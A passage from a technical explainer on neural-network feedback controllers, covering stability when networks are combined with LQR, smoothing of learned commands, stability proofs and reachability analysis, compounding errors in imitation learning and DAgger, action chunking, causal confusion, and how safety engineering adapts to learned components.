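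Adding a classical controller to the network largely solved the problem. A linear quadratic regulator, or LQR, is the rule that minimises a chosen running cost for a linear approximation of the plant near its target. It multiplies the state by a fixed table of gains, K. If the target is at zero, one of the new designs computes:

u(x) = −Kx + N(x) − N(0)

A further function keeps the result within the actuators' limits. The network N corrects the linear rule far from the target. Subtracting N(0) makes the total command exactly right at the target, so the plant can rest there.

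Networks of the two new designs stabilised the plant in every run, even when their test accuracy was very low. An earlier design that also included the LQR failed in only two cases. Plain networks that learned the command directly failed as readily as those that learned the cost of each state, so the improvement came from the linear part. Adding this part did not raise the cost of control, and the stable network controllers usually had lower running costs than the LQR alone.

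The example plant suggests why this works. Any rule u = −gx stabilises it if g lies between 0.1 and 2.1. If the linear part supplies a gain of 0.6, the network can change the slope by almost 0.5 in either direction without destabilising the plant. A plain network has to learn the whole slope from data. However, computing K requires a good model of the plant near its target. By the rule of three, a controller that succeeds in a hundred runs could still fail from up to 3 per cent of such starting states.

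*Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) reports a similar failure in a simulation of a much smaller plant, with a single state variable. The network's mean squared error on its calibration data was 0.0001, yet the plant ran away in 64 of 100 runs. The cause was partly different, because the plant had to make much larger movements than the calibration data contained.

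### Commands that shake the plant

A stable loop can also damage the machine. With u = −2x, the example plant follows x(k+1) = −0.9x(k), so its deviation shrinks by a tenth and changes sign at each step. Starting from 0.01, the commands add up to 0.2 in total size, compared with 0.012 for u = −0.6x. The actuator does about seventeen times as much work and takes longer to reduce the deviation. A steep rule also amplifies sensor noise, since the noise in the command is roughly the measurement noise multiplied by the slope.

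Reinforcement learning often produces rules like this because the usual score measures how well the plant performs and ignores how roughly the controller drives it. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout et al., 2020) showed this on a deliberately easy problem, in which the ideal command equalled the remaining gap. Instead, the trained networks tended to switch between two extreme commands and oscillate around the target. The researchers suspected that training gets stuck in this behaviour if it appears early. They also found it more common when a network could issue commands much faster than the plant could respond.

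They then flew a small four-rotor drone with the best network from an earlier project, Neuroflight. In simulation, that network had followed the pilot's commands more closely than a conventional controller, with an average error of 7.3 degrees per second against 11.4. On the real drone the two were about equally accurate, but the network's rapidly oscillating commands made the drone draw 22.87 amps on average, against 8.07 with the conventional controller. Such oscillation overheated the motors and could make the drone unflyable.

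Mysore and colleagues addressed this by adding two penalties to training, one for large changes between successive commands and one for different commands in nearly identical states. Ten networks trained this way drew 4.86 amps on average, almost 80 per cent less than the Neuroflight network, and all ten were fit to fly. But they followed the pilot less closely, with an average error of 9.28 degrees per second, compared with 5.19 for the Neuroflight network.

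The obvious alternative is to filter the network's commands before they reach the motors. But a filter adds delay, and the network learned to control the plant without that delay. In Mysore and colleagues' tests on the easy problem, some filters caused mild overshoot and oscillation, and one caused a complete loss of control. Training the network with the filter in place also failed on the drone. With a filter, the plant's response depends on past commands, so the network needs a record of the past as well as the present state, which makes the problem harder to learn.

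Smoothing has since become its own research topic, but it still trades off against performance. *Athena-WBC* (2026), on whole-body control of humanoid robots, reports that training without smoothness terms improved tracking but made the average change between commands 2.7 times larger. The commands showed more rapid variation than an existing controller's on 4,309 of 4,319 test clips. Adding Mysore and colleagues' penalties recovered only part of the lost smoothness.

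The most recent of these studies, *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026), focuses on when to apply the penalty. Its method penalises only changes between successive commands and increases the penalty steadily during training, so that the network can learn the task first. If two states lead to the same next state, the penalty pulls both their commands towards the next state's command, and so towards each other. This also makes the network less sensitive to noise.

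On five simulated tasks, the method lowered a standard measure of rapid variation by an average of 63.2 per cent compared with unsmoothed training. With one training algorithm, applying the full penalty from the start reduced a simulated four-legged robot's score from 3,656 to 2,572, while increasing the penalty gradually raised the score to 4,251. But when Ahn and colleagues added heavy sensor noise to a simulated one-legged robot, the smoothed controller's score still fell by about two-fifths, compared with about half for one unsmoothed controller.

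Smoother control also helps in buildings, where equipment that keeps switching on and off wastes energy. According to *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), smoother learned control of heating and cooling reduced switching by 60 per cent.

However, smoothing does not always work. In *Spiking Neural Networks for Continuous Control via End-to-End Model-Based Learning* (2025), a simulated robot arm often overshot and oscillated near its target. Penalties on large and rapidly changing commands slowed learning and did not fully stop the oscillation. The arm succeeded most often without them. It is also unclear why such penalties sometimes help. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) attributes some strong earlier results to an indirect effect, the smoothing of the value function (the training program's estimate of future score).

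### Learning while the plant runs

Letting a network keep learning in service is meant to correct errors that persist when its weights are fixed, but the weight updates form a second feedback loop, which can destabilise the control loop. Other self-adjusting controllers carry the same risk, and one contributed to the loss of an X-15 rocket plane in 1967.

Switching between versions of a controller can make a plant unstable even when each version is stable on its own. Consider a plant with two state variables, p and q. Under rule A, the next p is 2q and the next q is zero. Under rule B, the next p is zero and the next q is 2p. Either rule alone brings the plant to rest within two steps. But if the plant starts at p = 1 and q = 0, and the controller alternates between the rules beginning with B, the state becomes q = 2, then p = 4, then q = 8, doubling at every step. If the controller kept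 each rule for at least two steps, the plant would come to rest.

Lippi's general remedy is to separate the time scales, which means the network must change slowly enough for the plant to settle between changes. His convergence proof assumes that a conventional controller stays in the loop and makes the plant settle for any fixed set of weights. It also assumes that the slope of the loss changes no faster than some limit c as the weights change. The updates then converge if the learning rate, which scales each update, is below 2/c.

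The limit of 2/c is easiest to see with a single weight and a loss of constant curvature c. Each update multiplies the weight's distance from its best value by 1 − (learning rate × c). If c is 10, a learning rate of 0.05 halves the distance each time. A rate of 0.25 multiplies it by −1.5, so the weight overshoots by more at every update.

Lippi tested the idea on a simulated robot joint:

x(k+1) = 1.05x(k) + 0.15x(k)³ + u(k) + noise

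A conventional controller first moved the joint through swings of 0.3 radians while the program recorded 150 samples to train a network with eight hidden units. The cubic term adds only 0.004 at 0.3 radians, compared with 1.2 at 2 radians, so the network had almost no chance to learn it. The network then assisted the conventional controller on much larger swings.

| Controller | Mean squared tracking error |
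|---|---|
| Conventional controller alone | 0.204 |
| With a frozen network | 0.122 |
| With a network learning at a suitable rate, with limited updates | 0.0044 |
| With a network learning too slowly | 0.710 |
| With a network learning fast, without limits on its updates | 19.3 |

A mean squared error of 19.3 corresponds to being about 4.4 radians off, and the joint had mechanical stops at 5 radians. Unlimited learning was therefore far worse than no learning, and learning too slowly was also worse than using the conventional controller alone.

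These averages make the frozen network look better than it was, because they include only the 36 runs in which it kept control. They also don't show how well the network with limited updates performed in the other 64. The test also did not meet the conditions of the proof, which require the conventional controller to keep the plant stable with any fixed weights. With the frozen network, the plant became unstable in most runs. Lippi acknowledges that checking the conditions across the whole operating range is impractical, and that limiting the updates is a rule of thumb.

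This is also a small simulation of a single joint, and Lippi says that extending the method to machines with several joints still requires work. A classical adaptive controller, which adjusts the coefficients of a simple formula, had an error of 0.0062 on the same plant, nearly as low as the network's. Such controllers also have an established stability theory.

Successful control also makes learning harder, because a plant that stays near its target produces little information about how it behaves elsewhere. A network that updates on one sample at a time can forget what it learned about other conditions as it adapts to the present ones. Lippi considers this harmless for simple repetitive movements, but suggests that a machine whose operation changes abruptly may need to keep training on old samples.

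### Proving that a loop is stable

Testing can miss a destabilising error, so for some controllers engineers try to prove that none exists. The oldest approach uses Lyapunov functions. For the example plant, let W = x². Under the rule u = −0.6x, W falls to a quarter of its value at each step, so the deviation must die out. Under u = −0.05x, W grows by about 10 per cent at each step.

For a network with output f(x), W falls whenever |1.1x + f(x)| is smaller than |x|. For positive x, this means:

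−2.1x < f(x) < −0.1x

The inequalities are reversed for negative x. If the condition holds for every nonzero deviation up to r, and the network's output is continuous, then every trajectory that starts within r approaches the target. Proving this requires checking the network's output over that range, but not simulating trajectories. A network that gives even a small nonzero command at the target violates the condition near the target, which shows why Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues subtracted N(0).

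With more state variables, finding a suitable W is harder. Engineers often make W a second neural network and train it together with the controller. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Train the controller and W so that W falls at a large sample of states.
2. Search for counterexamples, states where W does not fall, and train on those too.
3. Use a verifier to prove that W falls throughout a region, including between the samples.
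4. Find the largest value of W whose whole interior lies inside that region. A plant that starts there can never leave, because leaving would require W to rise.

The verifier in the third step calculates limits on the network's output. Suppose the input to a ReLU unit, z, lies between −1 and 3. The unit's output is then at least zero and at most 0.75z + 0.75, the straight line joining its values at the two ends. Replacing every unit with such a pair of lines, layer by layer, gives upper and lower limits on the command that are linear in the measurements. If these limits are too loose to prove the result, the verifier can divide the range into smaller pieces and repeat the calculation on each.

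Mobility Engineering Technology's *Creating and Verifying Stable AI-Controlled Systems in a Rigorous, Flexible Way* describes how researchers at MIT and elsewhere used this approach with a verifier called α,β-CROWN. Their search for counterexamples needed less computation, which let them handle more complex systems than earlier methods could. The demonstrations were still modest simulations of a drone that moved in two dimensions and measured its surroundings with lidar, a pendulum balanced upright, and a vehicle following a path. The guarantees did not yet cover disturbances such as gusts of wind.

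Reachability analysis calculates where the plant could be after each step, given a set of possible starting states. It calculates limits on the network's commands over that set, uses the plant's equations to find a set that contains every possible next state, and repeats the process from the new set. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the plant is safe for as many steps as the analysis covers. If one of the sets fits inside an earlier one, the plant will stay within the sets already calculated, so the guarantee can extend indefinitely.

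These sets are normally larger than the true ones, which are too hard to calculate. The extra size can never cause the analysis to miss a danger, but it can produce false alarms. If the example plant starts somewhere between −0.01 and 0.01 under u = −0.6x, the commands lie between −0.006 and 0.006. An analysis that does not track which command belongs to which state must include the case where a plant at 0.01 receives a command of +0.006, so the next set extends to 0.017. After ten steps the set extends to about 2, even though the plant itself is within 0.00001 of its target.

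*Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) avoids most of this problem by keeping the linear relationship between the measurement and the command. Its reachable sets were five times less conservative than the best earlier method's and took 150 times less computing time. The paper applies the method to a drone model and to a system with 270 state variables. The basic version assumes a linear plant with known coefficients and known limits on every disturbance and sensor error. An extension handles polynomial dynamics.

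Evans and Armellin (2026) studied spacecraft, whose equations are more strongly nonlinear, in *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods*. They approximated the spacecraft's motion under the network's control with polynomials, dividing the set of starting states until each polynomial was accurate over its piece. They then calculated bounds on outcomes such as how closely the spacecraft approaches its target.

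Their first network, which had four inputs, guided a spacecraft to a rendezvous in orbit. Success required a position error of at most 5 metres and a speed error of at most 1 centimetre per second. The method divided the starting region into 35 pieces and found 30 of them safe, covering 92.2 per cent of the region. The other five may also be safe, because the limits can overestimate the true error.

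Evans and Armellin's second network had seven inputs and steered a spacecraft from Earth to Mars. In two directions, even the smallest shift from the planned starting position put the spacecraft in a region where its arrival speed might exceed the limit. Evans and Armellin say one could argue that this controller is inadequate for safe operation. Training it on 10 million samples of optimal control did not guarantee acceptable behaviour in flight.

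The starting states in these cases varied only in position, so the analysis divided up just two dimensions in the first case and three in the second, fewer than the number of inputs. The method also requires a smooth network, which rules out ReLU units. It estimates the error of its polynomials by extrapolating from their coefficients, so the results are somewhat weaker than a strict proof.

Everett and colleagues' 270-state example shows that the number of variables is not the only obstacle. The width of the starting set, the size of the network and how nonlinear the plant is also affect whether the limits stay tight enough to be useful. A proof for a large linear system is therefore weak evidence that the same method would work on a smaller aircraft model with strong nonlinearities.

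All these proofs apply to a model of the plant. The rule u = −0.6x is stable if the true growth factor is 1.1, or anything higher up to 1.6, but it fails if wear or extra load raises the factor further. It also fails at 1.1 if each measurement arrives two steps late. An engineer can account for some of this uncertainty in the proof, but fewer controllers will satisfy a proof that covers a wider range of plants. To cover every growth factor from 1.0 to 1.3, for example, a network's command for positive x has to lie between −2.0x and −0.3x, instead of between −2.1x and −0.1x for 1.1 alone.

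## Controllers trained on recordings, and errors that compound

A stability guarantee needs a limit on the network's error over a whole range of states. Recordings of an expert contain only the states the expert visited, and a good expert keeps the plant within a small part of that range. Fitting a controller to such recordings is called imitation learning. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, is ordinary supervised training.

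In a recording of the example plant, x(k+1) = 1.1x(k) + u(k), the expert's rule u = −0.6x brings the plant back from a deviation of 0.01. Suppose a network copies this rule perfectly for deviations up to 0.01, so its error on the recording is zero. For larger deviations, where it has no data, it repeats the strongest command in the recording, −0.006.

Suppose one wrong command leaves the plant at 0.07. The expert would command −0.042 and halve the deviation. The network commands −0.006, so the deviation grows to 0.071 and the next command is further from the expert's. The command is off by 0.036 at first, by 0.070 after twenty steps and by 0.73 after fifty, when the deviation has passed 1.2. From 0.05, the network would bring the plant back within the recorded range, but in 17 steps instead of the expert's three. The network recovers only from deviations smaller than 0.06, the point at which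 a command of −0.006 exactly cancels the growth.

*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes the same sequence in a driving game. The learned controller steers slightly differently from the human, and the car leaves the centre of the road. The images now differ from most of the training images, so the controller is more likely to make another error. That error takes the car towards the edge, where the human almost never drove, and the controller often drives off the road.

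Bagnell rejects the usual explanations. A simple linear rule was adequate for the steering task. The error on recordings held back from training was close to the training error, so the controller had not merely memorised its examples.

### Why the cost can grow with the square of the task length

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the guarantee for such a controller worsens with the square of the number of steps. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1. In the states that the expert visits at step t, the network's command differs from the expert's with probability ε_t. Let ε be the average of these probabilities, so that they add up to Tε.

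Given the same starting state and disturbances, the network's run is identical to the expert's until their commands first differ. The chance that this happens at step t is therefore at most ε_t. In the worst case, that step and every later one cost the maximum of 1, which adds at most T − t + 1. Summing over all the steps gives:

extra cost ≤ ε_1 × T + ε_2 × (T − 1) + … + ε_T × 1 ≤ T × (ε_1 + … + ε_T) = T²ε

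With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the extra cost can be as high as 10. If each error affected only the step on which it occurred, the extra cost would be about 0.1. It reaches 10 when all the errors fall on the first step, because a tenth of the runs then start wrongly and each has an extra cost of 100. If the errors are spread evenly, the extra cost is about 5. At 1,000 steps the bound is 1,000, which is the maximum cost of any run, so the bound provides no guarantee.

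Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that errors do compound this badly in some problems. In one example, a program predicts a sequence in which each output depends on the one before, so a mistake makes every later output wrong until another mistake reverses it. With an error rate of 0.001, their formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes in 100 steps.

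The growth is much slower if the expert could easily recover from the network's mistakes. Suppose one wrong command, followed by expert control for the rest of the run, adds at most u to the total cost. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is then at most uTε. In the same example, the bound is 0.3 if u is 3. But ε is now the error rate in the states that the network itself reaches, which cannot be measured from recordings of the expert. If a single mistake can send the car over a cliff, u may be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before.

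### Asking the expert about the learner's own mistakes

If the important error rate is the one in the learner's own states, the obvious remedy is to collect examples there. Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works as follows:

1. Record the expert and train a first controller on the recordings.
2. Let the learned controller run the plant, and note the states it reaches.
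3. Ask the expert for the right command in each of those states. The program records these corrections but does not carry them out.
4. Add them to all the earlier data, train a new controller, and return to step 2.

Ross and colleagues tested this on a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off anywhere. A linear controller chose the steering five times a second from a small image. Bagnell puts the rate for plain supervised training at three to four falls per lap. Training on more of the expert's laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were very similar and contained almost no recoveries. DAgger added one lap of corrections per round. After 5 rounds the kart almost never fell, and after 15 it did not fall at all.

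The same thing happened in a Super Mario game. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the plain imitator never learned what to do when it was pressed against one and often got stuck there. With DAgger, the early controllers also got stuck, but later ones learned from the expert's corrections how to get free.

Errors do not always compound this severely. Ross and colleagues also trained a program to read handwritten words one letter at a time, using its previous guess as a clue to the next letter. Accuracy was 83.6 per cent with ordinary training and 85.5 per cent with DAgger. The previous guess was only a small part of the input, so a wrong guess did limited harm.

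DAgger's guarantee is weaker than the kart result might suggest. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one of the trained controllers has an error rate, measured in the states it reaches itself, close to the best any single controller could achieve on the data from all the rounds. That controller may not be the last one trained, and the best achievable error rate may still be high. The proof also assumes that the training problem is convex, which is not true for neural networks, though Bagnell reports that the method works remarkably well in practice without this condition.

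Step 2 is difficult in practice because a controller that is known to be bad runs the plant. This is harmless in a game, but on a real machine someone has to be ready to take over. Ross and colleagues let the expert issue some of the commands during the early rounds, mainly to avoid collecting data on mistakes that later controllers will not make. This should also reduce the risk in those rounds, but it does not eliminate it.

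### Commands that are never exactly right

The T²ε bound counts each command as either right or wrong. This works when the network chooses between left and right, but a network that outputs a steering angle almost never matches the expert's angle exactly, so ε is close to 1 and the bound is useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) therefore analyzes how an error of a given size grows over a task of H steps.

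They chose conditions that look favourable. The plant is stable without any control, and it stays stable under the expert, whose rule is smooth and deterministic. The imitator must also be smooth and may respond only to the present state. It may add random noise, provided the noise is the same in every state. Whatever algorithm produces this imitator, there is some plant and expert in the family they constructed for which:

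expected extra cost ≥ C × min(1.05^H × ε_n, 1/(ML²))

Here ε_n is the error a learner can achieve in the expert's own states from n recordings, L and M limit the slope and curvature of the imitator's rule, and C is a constant. The factor 1.05^H is about 131 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. The other term caps the growth at a level that more recordings do not lower.

The proof relies on two plants that produce identical recordings. Each has two state variables, p and q, and two commands, u and v. With the free parameter in Simchowitz and colleagues' construction set to 0.2, they are:

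| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Next p | 1.2p + 0.3q + u | −0.95p + 0.3q + u |
| Next q | −0.3p + 0.6q + v | 0.6q + v |
| Expert's u | −1.2p − 0.3q | 0.95p − 0.3q |
| Expert's v | 0.3p | 0 |

Both plants come to rest without any control input. Each expert brings p to zero in one step, while q shrinks by 40 per cent a step. If every recording starts with p at zero, p stays at zero. Both experts then command u = −0.3q and v = 0, and nobody could tell from the recordings which plant produced them.

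Near the target, a smooth imitator that matches these recordings behaves like u = ap − 0.3q, and the recordings contain no information about a. Each step multiplies a small error in p by 1.2 + a on plant A and by a − 0.95 on plant B. Plant A is stable only if a lies between −2.2 and −0.2, and plant B only if a lies between −0.05 and 1.95, so no value of a stabilizes both. The best compromise, a = −0.125, lets the error grow by 7.5 per cent a step on either plant, so an error of 0.001 exceeds 1 within 100 steps.

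Both plants would stay stable if the controller sent no commands, but it would then not be imitating the expert. The imitation itself destabilizes plant A, because the influence of q restrains p, and the command −0.3q cancels that influence without replacing it.

In the full construction, some runs start in a separate region where the expert follows a complicated curve. The imitator has learned this curve only approximately, which is why p first leaves zero. If the imitator had information identifying the plant it was controlling, it could use a suitable a and avoid the problem.

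Simchowitz and colleagues prove a stronger result for plants that are unstable without control. The error can grow like 2^H, and no method that learns only from the expert's recordings can prevent this, however complex its controller. The proof needs a fairly large plant, with about 43 state variables for a 100-step task.

They also simulated a stable plant based on the proof. As training continued, the network's error on held-out recordings fell, but its error when controlling the plant rose. Sending random commands, or none, caused larger errors at first but eventually outperformed all the learned controllers, because the plant's stability kept those errors from accumulating.

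These are worst-case results on plants designed to be difficult, so they don't show that a typical robot behaves this way. But the trouble comes from recordings in which one variable hardly moves, and successful control normally produces such recordings.

### Controllers and recordings that escape the bound

The exponential bound for stable plants applies only to simple controllers, and a one-variable example shows how others can avoid it. Suppose the plant is either x(k+1) = 1.1x(k) + u(k) or x(k+1) = −1.1x(k) + u(k), and the controller has no information about which. Any fixed rule u = gx makes the error grow by at least 10 per cent a step on one of them. But a controller that commands −1.1x on one step and +1.1x on the next brings either plant to zero within two steps, with the error growing to at most 2.2 times its original size. A controller with memory can do better still by inferring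 the coefficient's sign from the plant's first response to a command.

Choosing between the two commands at random also works most of the time. This may partly explain why diffusion policies, which refine random numbers into a command, work well. Roboticists usually justify these policies by saying that experts do the same task in several ways. Simchowitz and colleagues found that the policies also helped in imitating an expert who does the task in only one way, although they call this evidence preliminary.

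The alternative is to change the recordings. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain behaviour cloning avoids exponential growth if the expert stabilises the plant and the recorded states are well spread, which roughly means that they vary smoothly in every direction. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) shows that much less variation is enough. A program adds random noise to the expert's commands before they reach the plant, and the expert corrects the resulting deviations. The noise pushes the plant mainly in the directions that a command error would, so the recordings include the recoveries the network is most likely to need.

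In the example that opened this section, such noise might widen the recorded deviations from 0.01 to 0.08. A network that repeats its strongest recorded command outside that range would then recover from deviations up to 0.48, instead of 0.06.

The recording has to contain the command the expert intended, without the added noise. When Zhang and colleagues trained on the noisy commands instead, the results on a simulated two-legged runner were catastrophic. Some recordings should also be made without any added noise, because constant disturbance moves the plant away from the states it will normally occupy.

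Zhang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable mixture and a smooth plant that the expert stabilises, the error grows at most in proportion to the length of the task. In their simulations the method performed about as well as DAgger, although it collected all its data in one round and never let a partly trained controller run the plant. However, it requires deliberately disturbing a working plant. Zhang and colleagues accept that uniform noise may be undesirable for very dexterous robots, and operators of chemical reactors would probably object to it too.

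### When measuring less often helps

The two-plant example also suggests that an imitator might do better with less feedback. Suppose it has learned expert A's rule but is controlling plant B. If it measures the state at every step, it multiplies p by −2.15 each time.

Now suppose the imitator measures once, calculates 40 commands by simulating expert A on plant A, and sends them all without measuring again. The first command still makes p more than twice as large. But in the simulation p is then zero, so the other 39 commands include no correction for it, and plant B's own stability shrinks the real p by about 5 per cent a step. By the end of the block, p is at about 30 per cent of its starting value. If the imitator has learned expert B's rule and is controlling plant A, the figure is about 43 per cent. The error now shrinks from one block to the next, even though the imitator is still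 simulating the wrong plant.

Roboticists call this action chunking. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with long enough blocks, the error over the whole task is at most a constant multiple of the error on the expert's recordings, and the constant does not depend on the length of the task. Their main conditions are:

- The real plant is stable without the network's feedback.
- The network's rule would stabilise the plant that it implicitly simulates, though this simulated plant need not resemble the real one.
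- The robot carries out each block before the network measures again. Predicting a block and using only its first command does not help.

The necessary block length depends on the plant. In the example, with expert A's rule on plant B, p still grows from block to block if the blocks have 16 commands or fewer. According to Zhang and colleagues, the necessary length grows only with the logarithm of the plant's stability constants, and making blocks much longer than necessary adds little benefit.

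One test of the theory used a simulated robot arm that had to hang up a tool, with complete and accurate measurements of the state. Executing slightly longer blocks greatly increased the success rate, while training the network to predict further ahead made little lasting difference. Executing longer blocks was disastrous on the simulated runner, which is unstable without feedback.

The arm was stable because a conventional controller underneath the network continually drove it towards the commanded position. Feedback never stopped, and the network just contributed to it less often, so the result is only limited evidence against feedback in general. It supports giving the fast corrections to a controller whose stability an engineer can check, and keeping an unreliable network from interfering at every step.

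The drawback is that the network cannot respond to anything new during a block. At ten commands a second, a block of 40 lasts four seconds. That may be acceptable for a robot arm in an empty cell, but not for a car in traffic.

### Why scores on recordings mispredict driving

The difference between open-loop and closed-loop tests matters most in driving. An open-loop test compares the network's output with recordings, so every scene comes from a human's driving. In a closed-loop test, the network drives a real or simulated car. Open-loop tests are cheap, repeatable and need no simulator, but their scores can be badly misleading.

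Suppose a driver cruises at 15 metres per second for 55 seconds and then brakes steadily to a stop over 5 seconds. A program predicts that the car's speed a tenth of a second later will equal its present speed. The prediction is exact during the cruise and off by 0.3 metres per second during the braking, so its mean error over the minute is 0.025 metres per second. That error is small, but a car driven by this rule would never brake.

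The open-loop test averages out the rare braking. It also gives the program the human's actual speed after each prediction, so the program's errors never accumulate. An open-loop score can also be unfairly low. If the human passed a parked van on the left, a network that safely stopped behind it would score badly.

The racing-game experiments already showed this mismatch, since the controller that fell off the track several times a lap had a low error on held-out recordings. Zhang and colleagues later found evidence of it with a robot arm, where the same trained network succeeded far more often when it executed several commands between measurements. Its predictions on the recordings were the same either way, so comparing them with the recordings could not have revealed the difference.

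Closed-loop simulation also has weaknesses. If the other cars replay their recorded paths, one may rear-end a test car that brakes earlier than the original driver did, through no fault of the network. If they react to the test car, the result depends on how realistic their reactions are. Engineers can at least examine these errors by changing the simulated traffic and running the test again. They cannot correct an open-loop test this way, because its data do not include the consequences of the network's commands.

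### Copying the effect of braking instead of its cause

A network can also do well on recordings by relying on the wrong clue. Suppose the camera's view includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In one minute of driving, the driver brakes once, for five seconds, because a pedestrian steps out. At ten decisions a second, the rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong for only two of the 600 decisions, when the braking starts and when it ends, so it is 99.7 per cent accurate.

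Braking for the pedestrian is the correct rule, but it requires interpreting a difficult image. If that rule is right 99 per cent of the time, training will favour the brake light, which matches the recorded braking more often. Once the network is driving, it brakes only if the light is on, but the light comes on only if it brakes, so it never starts to brake.

Researchers call this causal confusion. The light is an effect of braking, but in the recordings it predicts the next command better than the cause of the braking does. More recordings of the same kind do not help, because the light comes on with the brake in all of them. An open-loop test does not expose the problem either, because the human's braking has already turned the light on.

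The light is easy to remove from the input, but the car's speed and the previous commands can mislead the network in much the same way. A car that is slowing down will usually keep slowing down, and a driver who steered left a tenth of a second ago is probably still steering left. A cautious engineer might remove these inputs too and give the network only the current image.

However, some tasks need memory. Bagnell describes a small aircraft that learned through DAgger to fly between trees almost as well as a human pilot. Its typical failure was to dodge a tree, lose sight of it, and then hit it sideways while avoiding the next one. Bagnell considered adding memory the best hope for improving such controllers, but a network that remembers its past commands can also learn to copy them.

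DAgger deals with the confusion more directly. When the learned controller fails to brake for a pedestrian in a simulator, the brake light stays off, but the expert's correction is to brake. A few such examples make the light a poor predictor of braking, so the network has to learn a better one. Adding noise to the expert's commands can also help, because a random tap on the brakes turns the light on when there is nothing to brake for.

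## How faults in learned controllers differ from faults in conventional systems

A network that brakes only when the dashboard brake light is already on is faulty, but none of its parts are broken. The camera works, the computer carries out every instruction correctly, and the weights are the ones that training produced. Conventional safety engineering concentrates on broken parts and incorrect instructions, so it can easily miss a fault like this.

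### The conventional method

The National Academies describe a standard safety assessment that starts with hazard analysis, which identifies what could cause harm and how. For a boiler, the main hazard is an explosion, and possible causes include a burner that stays on and a blocked outlet. Engineers estimate each hazard's likelihood and severity, choose safeguards, and write them down as requirements. One requirement might be that the burner must shut off within a second of the pressure passing 3 bar.

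In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list how each part could fail, what the failure would do to the system and how anyone would notice. If the boiler's pressure sensor loses its connection, the reading goes out of range and the controller can shut off the burner. If the sensor sticks at 2 bar, the failure is far more dangerous because the reading looks normal. Engineers usually handle this with redundancy, adding a second sensor so that the controller can shut off the burner whenever the two disagree.

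Engineers also trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. If the burner shuts off late, they can work back to a slow valve, or to a line of code that compares the pressure with 30 instead of 3. If the code is at fault, they correct that line and repeat the tests that depend on it.

### When examples replace the written requirement

The National Academies point out that the specification for a learned component is a set of training examples. An engineer can still write "stop for pedestrians", but nobody can write down which combinations of pixels show a pedestrian. A reviewer may notice that a requirement is missing from a list, but it is much harder to notice that a million images include nobody in a wheelchair. If an annotator forgets to mark a pedestrian in an image, the specification contains an error. The National Academies therefore want engineers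 to specify the data, including how many examples to collect and what variation they must cover.

Hazard analysis changes least, because hitting a pedestrian is a hazard whatever steers the car. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) changes more, because a network's parts are its weights, and a single weight has no failure modes in the way a sensor does. Engineers can treat the whole network as one part that might command too much, too little or the wrong direction, but how often it does so depends on its inputs, and the effect depends on the state of the plant. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, note that the same prediction error on a fast drone can be far worse near a wall than in an empty hallway.

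Engineers trace faults in learned controllers statistically. *CUPID* (2025) presents a method for robots that learn by imitation. A program runs the trained controller, records which attempts succeed, and estimates how the success rate would change if training gave each demonstration slightly more or less weight. Engineers can then remove the demonstrations that seem to do the most harm and retrain. This is the nearest counterpart to finding the faulty line of code in a conventional program, but it is much less exact. The estimate is a linear approximation, based on 25 attempts in the real-robot tests, and retraining changes the whole network.

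In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue that engineers should stop trying to make the network the trusted part. They propose placing an explicit description of the scene, listing objects, positions and uncertainties, between the network and the rest of the system. Engineers can write and check ordinary requirements for everything that uses this description. However, if the network omits a pedestrian, the planner may follow every requirement and still hit the pedestrian. Zheng and colleagues accept that perception errors carry over into the description, so they also call for monitoring during operation.

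### Distribution shift

The National Academies give three causes of distribution shift:

1. The training data leave out part of the operating domain, and the system enters it.
2. The training data come from a simulator that differs from the real plant. The Neuroflight drone controller, for example, tracked commands better than a conventional controller in simulation but no better in flight.
3. The mix of situations changes, so that rare cases become common.

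The third cause can raise the error rate even if the network has met every situation before. Suppose a network misreads 0.1 per cent of scenes on dry roads and 5 per cent in snow. If snow makes up 1 per cent of driving, the overall error rate is about 0.15 per cent. If the operator moves the cars to a region where snow makes up 30 per cent, the rate rises to 1.57 per cent. (Drift caused by the controller's own errors is a separate problem, since it can occur in surroundings that match the recordings.)

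A small change in conditions can be enough to make a learned controller fail. Many recent robot controllers are vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten of these models on simulated tasks with a robot arm. One model, π0, succeeded in 94.2 per cent of the original tests, but in only 15.8 per cent when the researchers changed the camera's viewpoint and 6.6 per cent when they changed the arm's starting pose.

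Newer designs have not removed the problem. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a model that coped well with changes of background and sensor noise, but whose score fell from 88.6 to 9.8 per cent when the camera moved. Real robots show a similar weakness, although it depends on the task. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a robot trained with several camera positions succeeded in only 5 of 30 attempts at a headphone-stand task when the camera was in a new position. A better training method raised this to 14. With the same method, the robot succeeded in all 30 attempts at a task with a laptop lid, which needs less precise alignment.

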